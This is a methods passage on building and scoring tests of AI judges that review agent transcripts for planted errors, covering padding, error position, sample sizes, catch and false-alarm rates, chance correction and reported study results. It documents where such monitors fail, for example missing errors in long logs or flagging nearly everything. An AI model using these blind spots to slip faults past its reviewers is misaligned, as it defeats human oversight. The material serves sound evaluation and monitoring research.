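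The grid leaves out the first and last fifths of the log, where accuracy on reading tests is often highest. The researcher can add columns there for the longer logs, since step 5 of 320 is under 2% of the way through.

Each length also needs a clean log with the same padding, because some judges may flag long logs more often whether or not they contain an error. That would look like a rising catch rate. One clean log per length is the minimum, but an exact match requires one for each combination of length and position, because the block sits at a different place in each. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) paired planted faults in a simulated support desk with the clean runs they came from. For four of the six fault types, one judge flagged the clean runs exactly as often as the faulty ones, so it was not detecting those faults.

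Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, ran a length-by-position test on written answers instead of agent logs. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 instructions at eight lengths each, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of each answer, and a similar but correct or harmless sentence at the same place in a second copy. The judge has to prefer the second copy. The correct sentence serves the same purpose as a sham edit.

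Longer answers had more insertion positions, one per 1,000 tokens. That gives $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$ insertions per instruction, or 7,200 pairs in the test across 100 instructions and two kinds of error.

The answer's content and the inserted error can both vary here, while the lamp grid holds them constant. The 8,000-token answer is a separately written or extended text, so its content can differ from the short answer's. GPT-4o wrote each false statement to suit the text around it, so the error changes along with its position. The harmful phrases came from a predefined list, which makes them easier to compare across positions.

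### What to pad with

The easiest padding is irrelevant text, such as pages from a novel. If the transcript is a support log about kettles, a researcher can be fairly sure that the novel adds no mistakes about them. But a novel is out of place in a support log, and a judge could reasonably report it as a fault. Putting the pages inside a long tool reply reduces this problem a little.

The kind of padding can matter as much as the amount. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to the instructions of agents working on harmful and harmless tasks. It compared random tokens, unrelated fiction, Wikipedia articles on the task's subject, and descriptions of other tasks. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, then Wikipedia, then random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order.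 For both models, random padding hurt performance more when it came after the task description than before it.

The study tested agents doing tasks, not judges reading logs, so the ranking may not hold for judges. But text resembling the real task could plausibly distract a judge more than fiction does. The study also found that GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 random tokens. A judge's refusals and malformed verdicts are not missed errors in the usual sense, so a researcher should count them separately at each length.

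The researcher could make the padding look more natural by using other customers' cases, which have the same format, the same tools and plausible order numbers. But these cases also contain mistakes. In the τ²-Bench customer-service tasks described earlier, experts marked 8% of the steps in successful runs as harmful. At that rate, the 148 steps needed to stretch the lamp log to 160 would add about 12 harmful steps. A judge that reported one of them would be right but would be scored as wrong under the answer key.

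Failed runs contain more errors. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical error in a failed run, found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run. Only one error in each run was critical. Agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, and 104 lasted until the end of the run.

Fan and colleagues found that judges had trouble telling acceptable exploration from wasteful repetition and from searches that the task required. An agent that opens three refund policies before finding the right one may have done nothing wrong, but a judge could still pick one of those steps as the error. Longer transcripts contain more of these near-errors, which a judge may choose instead of the planted error. Realistic padding therefore measures the combined effect of more text and more distractions, which is probably what a developer with long logs wants to know. Neutral padding comes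 closer to measuring the effect of text alone. Running both at the same lengths would give an estimate of how much the near-errors contribute.

Padding that continues the same task is the hardest to write. Suppose the customer asks at step 60 when the lamp will arrive. In the clean log the tool should return a delivery date, but in the faulty log it should reply that the order no longer exists. The padding then differs between the two logs and gives the judge new evidence. Requests that concern neither order, such as updating an address or checking loyalty points, avoid this problem.

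*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests lengthening tasks by adding operations whose correct end state is known, so that a researcher can check each one. In the shop, the agent could change the address and then read it back from the account. Retries are a bad way to lengthen a log because they add errors along with length. The paper notes that repeated failures can turn a task with twenty operations into one with eighty.

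KC repeats existing steps to test whether judges prefer longer logs. This method has a similar flaw, because a judge could rightly flag the repetition in the clean version of a log.

### Steps and tokens

A step can be a ten-word greeting or a 5,000-word web page, so two logs with the same number of steps can have very different token counts. Wang and colleagues list several other measures of length, including elapsed time and the number of changes to outside systems. In one of their examples, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two outside changes, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. It spent most of the run reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. A judge has far less to check in that log than in one with 98 steps of bookkeeping.

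In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. The agent received each problem, drawn from three families of artificial tasks, in three forms: one instruction per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all the instructions in a single turn. Each doubling of the number of operations lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 with the shortened history, 0.44 with the full history and 0.40 in a single turn. Mittal concluded that the number of dependent steps, not context length, drives the decline.

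That conclusion seems too strong. Shortening the history may have removed information that the agent needed, and none of the conditions added irrelevant text while holding the number of operations constant. The result is also about agents, not judges. To test a judge, a researcher can keep 40 steps and lengthen the tool replies until the log has as many tokens as the 160-step version. If the catch rate falls equally in the lengthened log and the 160-step log, tokens probably matter more than steps.

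### Dependency distance

In the lamp grid, the order list always comes two steps before the wrong cancellation. A judge that finds the error at step 80 of 160 has shown only that it can compare two nearby steps in the middle of a long log. Many real mistakes contradict something much further away, which this grid does not test.

The researcher can vary this distance without changing transcript length or error position. In the middle cell of the 160-step row, 75 padding steps come before the order list. Moving some of them to between steps 3 and 4 keeps the error at step 80 but widens the gap between the list and the cancellation. Moving none, 25 or all 75 gives dependency distances of 2, 27 and 77. The agent still repeats the customer's request just before cancelling, so the only distant information is which number belongs to which item. A real agent might list the orders again, but the padding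 must not, because that would put the evidence close to the error.

An error at step 8 can't depend on something 50 steps earlier, so a grid that crosses every position with every dependency distance will have some empty cells at the early positions.

Wang and colleagues propose, but did not run, a dependency-delay design for agents, in which a researcher varies the number of steps between the agent observing a fact and using it. They suggest crossing this delay with different ways of summarising the history, because a summary might drop the fact. The equivalent for a judge is to compare reading the full log with reading a summary of its earlier part. Wang and colleagues also recommend assigning conditions at random to tasks or trials, keeping clean controls and including both successful and failed runs.

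Their analysis of natural failures suggests also varying when the evidence against the error appears. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 68 of them the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The evidence was already there when the error occurred in 32 of the 68, and came later in the other 36. The lamp log covers only the first case. To cover the second, the researcher could leave the goods out of the order list and identify the desk lamp in a cancellation receipt 2, 27 or 77 steps after step 5.

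*CTXAgent* (2026) varies distance in tests of agents' memory. Each session places information among filler tasks, and the agent must use it 3, 10, 25, 50 or 90 turns later, and up to 200 turns later in the longest session. The information can be a fact the user stated, a standing rule, such as ending every reply with a reference line, or a value from a file. The test deletes the file before the next turn, so only the conversation still holds the value. A researcher could turn each kind of information into a planted error for a judge. Broken rules are especially useful because the researcher can plant the violation at any later step while the rule stays at the start.

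The number of linked steps is a separate variable from the distance between them. *ProgramDistill* (2026) varied how many dependent repairs an agent had to make to a web application. As the number of repairs rose from one to eight, the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the median amount of text per step grew only 2.3 times. Scores also fell as the number of repairs rose among runs with similar amounts of text. If judges behave the same way, an error that takes four comparisons to expose will be harder to catch than one that takes a single comparison over the same distance.

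### Holding difficulty fixed over 100 turns

A planted error should be as hard to notice at step 256 as at step 8, apart from the effect of its position. The lamp grid does this by using the same error everywhere. A study with many different errors needs another way to hold difficulty constant.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, built a 12-level difficulty ladder for a dialogue benchmark called CDR-Stream. In each 100-turn dialogue, the user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asks a question at every turn. A program computes the right answer. Each level changes one thing, such as the number of events per turn or the number of distracting sentences. Before the main test, Şenol measured each model's accuracy on single turns and chose levels at which the model would answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. The target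 accuracy for the easy setting was 75–92%.

Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20 for all three models tested, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Harder questions can't explain that fall, because accuracy over turns 21–100 was still only 10–14% in dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout. When the models instead received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, accuracy was 82–86%.

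Length might not explain it either. As a dialogue grows, the models also have more updates to track and more of their own wrong answers in the history, and the summary removes all of these at once. Şenol acknowledges that the design can't separate them. The question also always comes at the end of the text, so $a$ in the identity above is always zero, and absolute position and length grow together. The benchmark therefore can't measure the effect of moving a question within a dialogue of fixed length.

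A researcher could still borrow Şenol's idea of difficulty levels, sorting planted errors by how often judges catch them in short logs and then comparing catch rates at different lengths and positions within each level. Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, was too accurate for even the hardest levels Şenol tried, so tests of stronger judges will need harder errors.

### How many transcripts

Suppose a judge catches 80% of the errors in one cell, and the researcher wants to detect a fall to 65% in another. Common targets are a 5% significance level (the chance of declaring a difference when there is none) and 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size). If every transcript is independent, the number needed in each cell is

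$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.2275)}{0.15^2} \approx 136.$$

A 20-cell grid therefore needs about 2,700 faulty transcripts, plus the clean ones. Smaller falls take many more transcripts to detect. A fall to 50% takes 36 per cell, and a fall to 70% takes 291.

This calculation is for one comparison between two cells. A 20-cell grid has 190 possible pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 9 or 10 false differences if the judge did equally well everywhere. Choosing a few comparisons in advance is better. A researcher who only wants to compare the shortest logs with the longest can pool the five positions and needs only 28 transcripts per cell, or 560 for the grid. But with 28 transcripts, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so a dip confined to the middle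 of the longest logs could easily go unnoticed.

Pairing reduces the number. The researcher makes both the short and the long version from the same base transcript, and looks only at the cases where the judge catches one and misses the other. Let $D$ be the share of such cases and $\delta$ the difference between the two catch rates. The number of base transcripts needed is

$$N_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

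If the judge catches 20% of the errors only in the short version and 5% only in the long one, then $D = 0.25$, $\delta = 0.15$ and the researcher needs 85 pairs. That means 85 base transcripts and 170 verdicts, instead of 272 of each. Pairing reduces the number of verdicts because the judge tends to catch the same errors at both lengths. If its results on the two versions were unrelated, $D$ would be 0.41 and the researcher would need 141 pairs, which saves base transcripts but no verdicts. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) preregistered a paired test of length in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* and calculated its sample size, but haven't run it.

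Reuse has a cost when the researcher wants to know how well the judge does on transcripts in general. If 136 base transcripts each fill all 20 cells, the grid contains 2,720 transcripts, but they aren't 2,720 independent pieces of evidence. A standard approximation for the effective sample is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of transcripts from each base and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the 2,720 transcripts are worth about 406 for estimating the judge's average catch rate.

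Treating related test items as independent can produce false findings. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems tested on 40 software repositories with 10 tasks each. When they treated the tasks as independent, the analysis found at least one false difference in 18.8% of the simulations. Treating each repository as one cluster reduced this to 3.5%. Mohammadi derives several faulty runs from each clean one, and so resamples whole customer cases when computing margins of error.

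Long dialogues raise the same issue. Şenol calculates the smallest fall from 80% accuracy that a simple monitor could detect over a window of 20 turns. If the turns are independent, it is about 24 percentage points with one dialogue, 10 with six and 5 with 18. Turns in the same dialogue usually aren't independent, so the real figures are larger.

The lamp log is a single base transcript. Running a judge on it 136 times in every cell would show how much the judge's answers vary on that log, but not whether the judge would behave the same way on a different customer's case.

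## Scoring the judge: catches, false alarms and chance

A judge that flags every log it reads will catch every planted error. The catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean transcripts that the judge flags. If $c$ is the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the usual summary is the difference between them:

$$J = c - f.$$

This is Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests. According to the medical commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a test with an index of 1 is always right, one with an index of 0 provides no information, and one with a negative index is misleading. Flagging everything or flagging nothing gives an index of 0.

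Papers on AI judges often report the same two rates under other names. Sensitivity and recall both mean the catch rate, and specificity is $1-f$. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals $(1+J)/2$, so a judge that guesses gets 0.5.

Ranking judges by catch rate alone can put the worst one first. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 numbered solutions that three language models had written to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists and language models checked the solutions, and 107 ended up labeled as containing a reasoning error. These errors occurred naturally, but the scoring works the same way for planted ones. Eight judges read the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The table gives the results for five of them, and its last column is explained below.

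| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's index | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.69 | 0.90 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash caught the most errors, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Fable 5 caught slightly fewer errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro but has a better index because it rarely flagged a sound solution.

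Planted errors make this kind of mistake easy to spot because each faulty run has a clean counterpart. Mohammadi tested a judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, which four types of fault leave unchanged. On those types, the judge flagged clean and faulty runs equally often, yet its catch rate was still 34% to 76%. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs.

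### When catches and false alarms rise together

Suppose a judge reads the lamp logs at two lengths. At the shorter length it catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the clean logs. At the longer length it catches 95% and flags 60%. Its index, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, halves from 0.70 to 0.35, although a plot of the catch rate alone would show the judge improving with length.

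False alarms matter even more in practice, because most real logs have no errors. In 2,000 logs containing 100 errors, the judge would catch 80 errors at the shorter length and raise 190 false alarms, so 30% of its flags would be right. At the longer length it would catch 95 errors but raise 1,140 false alarms, so only 8% of its flags would be right. That is about 63 more false alarms for each additional error caught.

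Some developers might accept that trade, for example if a missed error could cost someone their savings. Youden's index weights catches and false alarms equally, so a researcher should also report both rates and let readers apply their own weights.

This pattern also occurs in practice. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* that catches and false alarms rose together as a judge reviewed more at once.

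### Thresholds and the ROC curve

When a judge gives each transcript a score, lowering the score needed for a flag raises both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

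The AUC helps to explain why an index has fallen. The judge in the example may be worse at telling faulty logs from clean ones when the logs are long, or it may give higher scores to all long logs. If the scores of clean and faulty logs follow bell curves of equal width, the judge's rates imply an AUC of 0.93 at the shorter length and 0.84 at the longer one. The best threshold for the longer logs would give an index of 0.51 instead of 0.35. Nearly half of the fall would then come from a threshold that is too low for long logs, which the developer could raise, and the rest from a reduced ability to tell the two kinds of log apart.

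Actual scores rarely follow such neat curves, but a researcher can compute the AUC from the scores directly, without assuming any shape.

### Naming the right step

Exact localisation accuracy is the share of faulty transcripts in which the judge names the right step. Some researchers also count near misses. Let $t_i$ be the true step in transcript $i$ and $\hat{t}_i$ the step that the judge names. Over $N$ faulty transcripts, accuracy within $k$ steps is

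$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(|\hat{t}_i - t_i| \le k\right),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Setting $k=0$ gives exact accuracy. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines both versions for the root-cause step of a failed run. If the judge passes a faulty transcript, it has named no step, and Yeadon and colleagues count that as wrong.

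Their judges flagged 62% of the faulty solutions on average and missed the other 38%. They named the right step in only 26% of all faulty solutions, a step that was too early in 15%, and one that was too late in 21%. An experiment on position should report early and late answers separately, since a judge that tends to answer too early will look better on errors near the start.

A judge can also score well on detection without finding the error. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the judges the right answer to each question, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but exact localisation rose only from 26% to 38%. A rule that compared only final answers, without reading any reasoning, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on the same solutions. It would miss all 24 faulty solutions that reached the right answer, and it could not locate any errors. Similarly, if a planted error ruins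 the outcome of a task and the judge can see that outcome, the judge may flag the transcript without finding the error.

Counting near misses makes the most sense when the labels are uncertain. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of the time and came within one step of each other 64% of the time. The location of a planted error is usually clearer, but a judge that names step 6 of the lamp log, where the agent reports the wrong cancellation as a success, is still close.

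The choice of $k$ can change the results a great deal. On the hand-built logs of Who&When, the configurations of Rafi and Kim's method identified the exact step 22–29% of the time, and the best result within five steps was 53%. On the same logs, Zhang and colleagues found that judging step by step was best for exact answers and answers within one step, but reading the whole log at once did better with wider windows. Researchers should therefore fix $k$ before seeing the results.

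### How chance changes with length

A random guess names the right step 10% of the time in a 10-step log and 1% of the time in a 100-step log. Near misses are also much easier to get by luck in short logs. A random guess in a log of $n$ steps, where $n$ is larger than $k$, comes within $k$ steps of the error with probability

$$\frac{(2k+1)\,n - k(k+1)}{n^2},$$

if the error is equally likely to be at any step. For $k=5$ this is 80% in a 10-step log and 11% in a 100-step log. Always naming step 5 of a 10-step log would be right every time. This is why both Zhang and colleagues and Rafi and Kim leave the short logs of Who&When out of their results for near misses.

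The standard correction measures how much of the distance between chance and perfection the judge has covered. With accuracy $A$ and chance accuracy $A_0$, the score is

$$S = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

Suppose a judge names the right step in 40% of 10-step logs and 34% of 100-step logs. Its chance-corrected score is $(0.40-0.10)/0.90 = 1/3$ for the short logs and $(0.34-0.01)/0.99 = 1/3$ for the long ones. The six-point drop is entirely due to the lower chance of guessing the right step, which falls from 10% to 1%.

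Yeadon and colleagues calculate chance accuracy slightly differently. They keep the judge's flags and randomise only the step it names, since a judge can't locate an error by luck in a transcript that it passes. A judge that flags 60% of faulty 10-step transcripts therefore has a chance accuracy of 6%. Accepting answers within one step of the error raised their judges' accuracy by 11 points but raised chance accuracy by 14. After correction for chance, the two scores were nearly identical, at 0.199 for exact answers and 0.201 for answers within one step. The judges therefore named a step next to the error no more often than luck would predict.

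### How false alarms compound

Some judges check each step separately and flag the transcript if any step looks wrong. If such a judge wrongly flags a clean step with probability $q$, and its mistakes are independent, it flags a clean transcript of $n$ steps with probability

$$f = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 2\%$, the judge flags 18% of clean 10-step runs and 87% of clean 100-step runs.

These false alarms also inflate the catch rate, because a wrong flag on a faulty transcript still counts as a catch. If the judge recognised the planted error itself half the time at every transcript length, its scores would be as follows.

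| Steps | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 18% | 0.40 |
| 30 | 72% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 93% | 87% | 0.06 |

The judge is equally good at recognising the error in every row, but its verdict on a long transcript is almost worthless.

Localisation suffers too if the judge's answer is the first step it flags. It can name the planted error only if it has raised no false alarm earlier, which happens with probability $(1-q)^{t-1}$ for an error at step $t$. The same judge would be right 46% of the time for an error at step 5 and 10% of the time for one at step 80. Accuracy plotted against position would fall steeply even if the judge's attention stayed the same throughout.

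A real judge's mistakes are probably not independent. A judge that mistakes one of the agent's habits for an error may flag it ten times in one log and never in another, so its false-alarm rate would rise more slowly with length. Yeadon and colleagues had judges read solutions one step at a time. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 82% of the sound solutions, compared with 92% when it read them whole, and Fable 5 flagged about 3%, compared with 4%. On average the judges did slightly worse one step at a time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.61 instead of 0.64. These solutions were short (the faulty ones typically had 10 to 13 steps), so the test is weak evidence about logs of 100 steps.

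Developers can control false alarms for the run as a whole. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) records the highest suspicion score that each successful run reached at any step. It then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those maximums exceeds it, with a margin for sample size. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm, a developer needs at least 59 successful runs.

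The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Longer runs have more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold set on 10-step runs will probably be too low for 100-step runs. Ameur and colleagues note more generally that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so they may not carry over from one agent to another. This is another reason to include clean logs at every length.

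### Baselines that never read the transcript

Random guessing is a weak baseline if failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, or if errors tend to fall in the same place. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared failure detectors with a baseline that uses only transcript length, and methods for locating errors with one that uses only step position.

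The runs come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer and a program checks the final state of the database. The study focuses on silent failures, in which the task is left undone but no error message appears. In these cases, the agent usually gives up and hands the customer over to a human.

The detection experiment used 660 runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only 64 of which succeeded. Ranking the runs by transcript length gave an AUC of 0.64, and ranking by number of steps gave 0.72. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones (AUC 0.74), but failed retail runs tended to be slightly shorter (0.46).

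An AI judge did worse than either baseline. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each run was to have failed. It answered 100 for 640 of the 660 runs, including every success, and 0 for the rest. They then scored the runs by the probability the model gave to a "failed" verdict, which varied much more from run to run, and got an AUC of 0.43. They attribute this to the transcripts, which often don't show whether a run succeeded because a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one. They tried only one judge and one prompt for detection, so this isn't evidence that AI judges in general do worse than a step count.

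Their own detector measures how far the agent's activations, the numbers inside the model as it decides on its next step, are from those in successful runs. Its AUC was 0.79 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.86), which is clearly better than transcript length, and it was still 0.68 after they removed the part of the score that length could predict. The advantage over step count is less certain, because the step-count score of 0.72 falls inside the detector's interval and the tests they planned in advance compare the detector with transcript length and a text-similarity measure, but not with step count.

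For location, a rule that always names the last step was right 67–96% of the time on three sets of runs, and no method tested came close on all three. The table shows results for the activation-based locator and a Mistral judge, which answered once with a standard prompt and once after being told that giving up counts as the decisive step.

| Runs | Always the last step | Activations | Judge, standard prompt | Judge, told the rule |
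|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 8B agent | 88% | 53% | 41% | 85% |
| Airline, 70B agent | 67% | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| Retail, 8B agent | 96% | 12% | – | – |

The labelling rule explains most of this. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and checked at each point whether the correct actions could still complete the task. A step was decisive if it made the task impossible to complete. Only 66 of the 596 failures in the 660-run set had such a step. When an agent simply gives up, the task remains possible, so they labelled the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. The judge often chose an earlier step as the root cause, which is reasonable but isn't what the labels mark.

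They also scored the position rules on 38 failures with a decisive step that replay had confirmed. The best rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for a random guess. A random guess can do that well only if many of the runs are extremely short, so these failures can't show much about position in long logs.

Naagarajan and Streif argue that researchers should report the gain over the best position rule,

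$$L = A - A_{\text{pos}},$$

where $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step, whichever does best. They pick the rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that the baseline doesn't benefit from being chosen on its own test data. They also report an interval for the gain, test it against the rule, and correct for the number of methods compared. Dividing the gain by $1 - A_{\text{pos}}$ gives a score like $S$, but it becomes unstable when the rule is nearly always right. On the retail runs, the activation-based locator gets −23.3.

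A method with a positive gain has used more than the positions covered by those rules. A method can use the content and still have a negative gain, as the judge's early answers illustrate.

This correction removed many apparent successes when applied to 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks. Of the 30 method-and-dataset pairs that Naagarajan and Streif tested themselves, six beat the position rule after correction. All six were judges looking for the first mistake in mathematical solutions, where position is little help. Six of the ten published results they checked on Who&When also beat the rule. The best method on the automatically generated logs was right in 51.6% of cases, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step. On the hand-built logs, the best result in the original Who&When paper was 8.6%, less than the 12.1% for always naming the last step.

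The choice of rules matters, however. Always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the automatically generated logs, slightly more than the original paper's best result of 25.4%.

Researchers who plant errors can remove most of these regularities in advance. A log with one edited step has as many steps as its clean counterpart, so step count alone gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. Replayed runs can end up longer or shorter than the originals, so their step-count baseline needs checking.

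If errors are equally likely at every step, always naming the first, middle or last step is no better than a random guess. Natural errors often cluster near the start, which favours a judge that tends to answer early. The lamp grid's errors appear at only five relative positions, so always naming the middle step would be right in a fifth of the faulty logs, even at 320 steps, where a random guess is right 0.3% of the time. Moving each error a few steps forwards or backwards at random would solve this.

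### Intervals when transcripts share a base run

Another sample of transcripts could have changed any of these scores. For a single rate measured on independent transcripts, a researcher can use a Wilson interval, which *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes among its methods for comparing language models. The textbook margin, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, fails when the rate is close to 0 or 100%. For example, Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, which gives a textbook margin of zero, but the interval Mohammadi reports goes up to 3.6%.

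For transcripts that share a base run, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a clustered standard error, which also works for paired differences. For each pair of transcripts, let $d$ be 1 if the judge flags only the faulty version, −1 if it flags only the clean one, and 0 otherwise. The average of $d$ is Youden's index. With $n$ pairs in total, grouped by base run $b$,

$$\text{SE}(J) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_b \left(\sum_{i \in b} (d_{i,b} - J)\right)^2}.$$

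The inner sum adds the deviations within one base run before squaring. The standard error therefore grows if the pairs from a base run all deviate in the same direction, and stays close to the ordinary one if they are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

The AUC and the chance-corrected score have no such simple formula. For these, the researcher can draw base runs at random with replacement, keep all the transcripts made from each one, and recompute the score. Repeating this a couple of thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Yeadon and colleagues resample their 79 questions instead of their 237 solutions, because the three solutions to a question share its difficulty. Chandrahas's library also resamples whole clusters.

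To compare two lengths, the researcher should compute the fall in the index within each resample, so that both lengths use the same base runs. In the earlier example, the index fell from 0.70 to 0.35. If the verdicts on different versions are unrelated, the interval for that fall is about 0.23 to 0.47 with 136 base runs, each supplying one pair of transcripts at each length, and about 0.08 to 0.62 with 28. The intervals will be narrower if the judge tends to get the same base runs right at both lengths.

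Small numbers of base runs remain a problem even with the right method. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice out-of-date documents. One judge's catch rate minus false-alarm rate was −7 points over 14 clauses, with an interval from −38 to +20. The study does not count any main comparison on fewer than 10 clauses as significant.

Resampling can overstate significance when two methods rarely disagree. On the hand-built logs of Who&When, Naagarajan and Streif's text-based locator and the always-last rule differed on only three of 58 logs, and the locator was right on all three. Resampling gave a one-sided p-value of 0.044, which looks significant. An exact test on the three disagreements gave 0.125, the chance of three heads in a row.

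Averaging the judge's verdicts over several runs on each transcript also narrows the interval, but only up to a point, because this reduces the randomness in the judge's answers and not the differences between transcripts. In an example from Miller, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For the full lamp grid, that would mean listing 2,720 faulty transcripts from 136 base runs and counting the clean transcripts separately at each length.

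## Results for longer transcripts

Judges locate errors less accurately in longer transcripts. Four studies sorted natural runs by length, and all found lower accuracy among the longest ones. None changed the length of a run, though, so harder tasks, more mistakes or lower odds of a lucky guess could also explain the drop. The published figures are detailed enough for rough tests of these alternatives.

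### Natural runs

The four studies mean very different things by "long". Fan and colleagues found that step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points on the longest quarter of runs in each task set, depending on the model. This is smaller than the fall of 11 to 22 points in first-error accuracy mentioned earlier. Large commercial models generally lost less than small open ones. Judging by the published step counts, however, the longest quarter begins at about seven agent steps in GAIA and at 15 or fewer in the other sets, so the fall appears in logs that would count as short elsewhere.

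Zhang and colleagues had longer logs but few of them. The five length bands cover only the 58 hand-built logs in Who&When, or about 12 per band, so one log changes a band's score by about eight percentage points. With GPT-4o as the judge, as logs got longer, accuracy fell less for naming the faulty agent than for naming the faulty step, and judging one step at a time lost the most accuracy.

*TRAJDEBUG* tested newer models on 869 failed runs from seven task sets. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were asked in a single prompt to identify the critical step, and three more elaborate systems split the work across several calls. These methods got 35–50% right on the shortest runs and less than 15% on the longest. The paper's own method summarises distant steps, lists possible errors and discards those the agent later repaired. Its accuracy stayed above 20% on the longest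 runs.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has by far the longest logs, with 1,140 failed runs collected from five existing benchmarks. The runs average 156 steps, and the longest has 728. Twenty-two computer-science graduate students looked for the earliest decisive error in each run that was still unrepaired at the end, usually spending 30 to 40 minutes per run. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps follow that error.

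The table shows how often DeepSeek V4 Flash named the exact step with four of the six methods tested. ECHO combines the votes of several analyst calls. RCTA, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues designed, summarises the log in segments, picks up to 80 suspicious steps, rereads their original text and compares those steps with the instructions agents gave each other.

| Steps in the run | Runs | Whole log at once | One step at a time | ECHO | RCTA |
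|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 13.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 3.3% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

Most of the fall happens between the first two groups. After that, RCTA's accuracy has no clear trend, and the small rises and falls probably mean little. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested RCTA three times on the same 30 runs, it scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and it named the same step in any two attempts only 50–57% of the time.

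A stronger model helps somewhat. On a fixed subset of 200 runs, reading the whole log at once gave 7.5% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11.0% with Kimi K3 and 17.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. RCTA reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

### Planted errors

Published transcripts with planted errors tend to be short. Runs in Who&When Pro average 7.5 steps, and *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) planted faults in runs of up to 16 steps.

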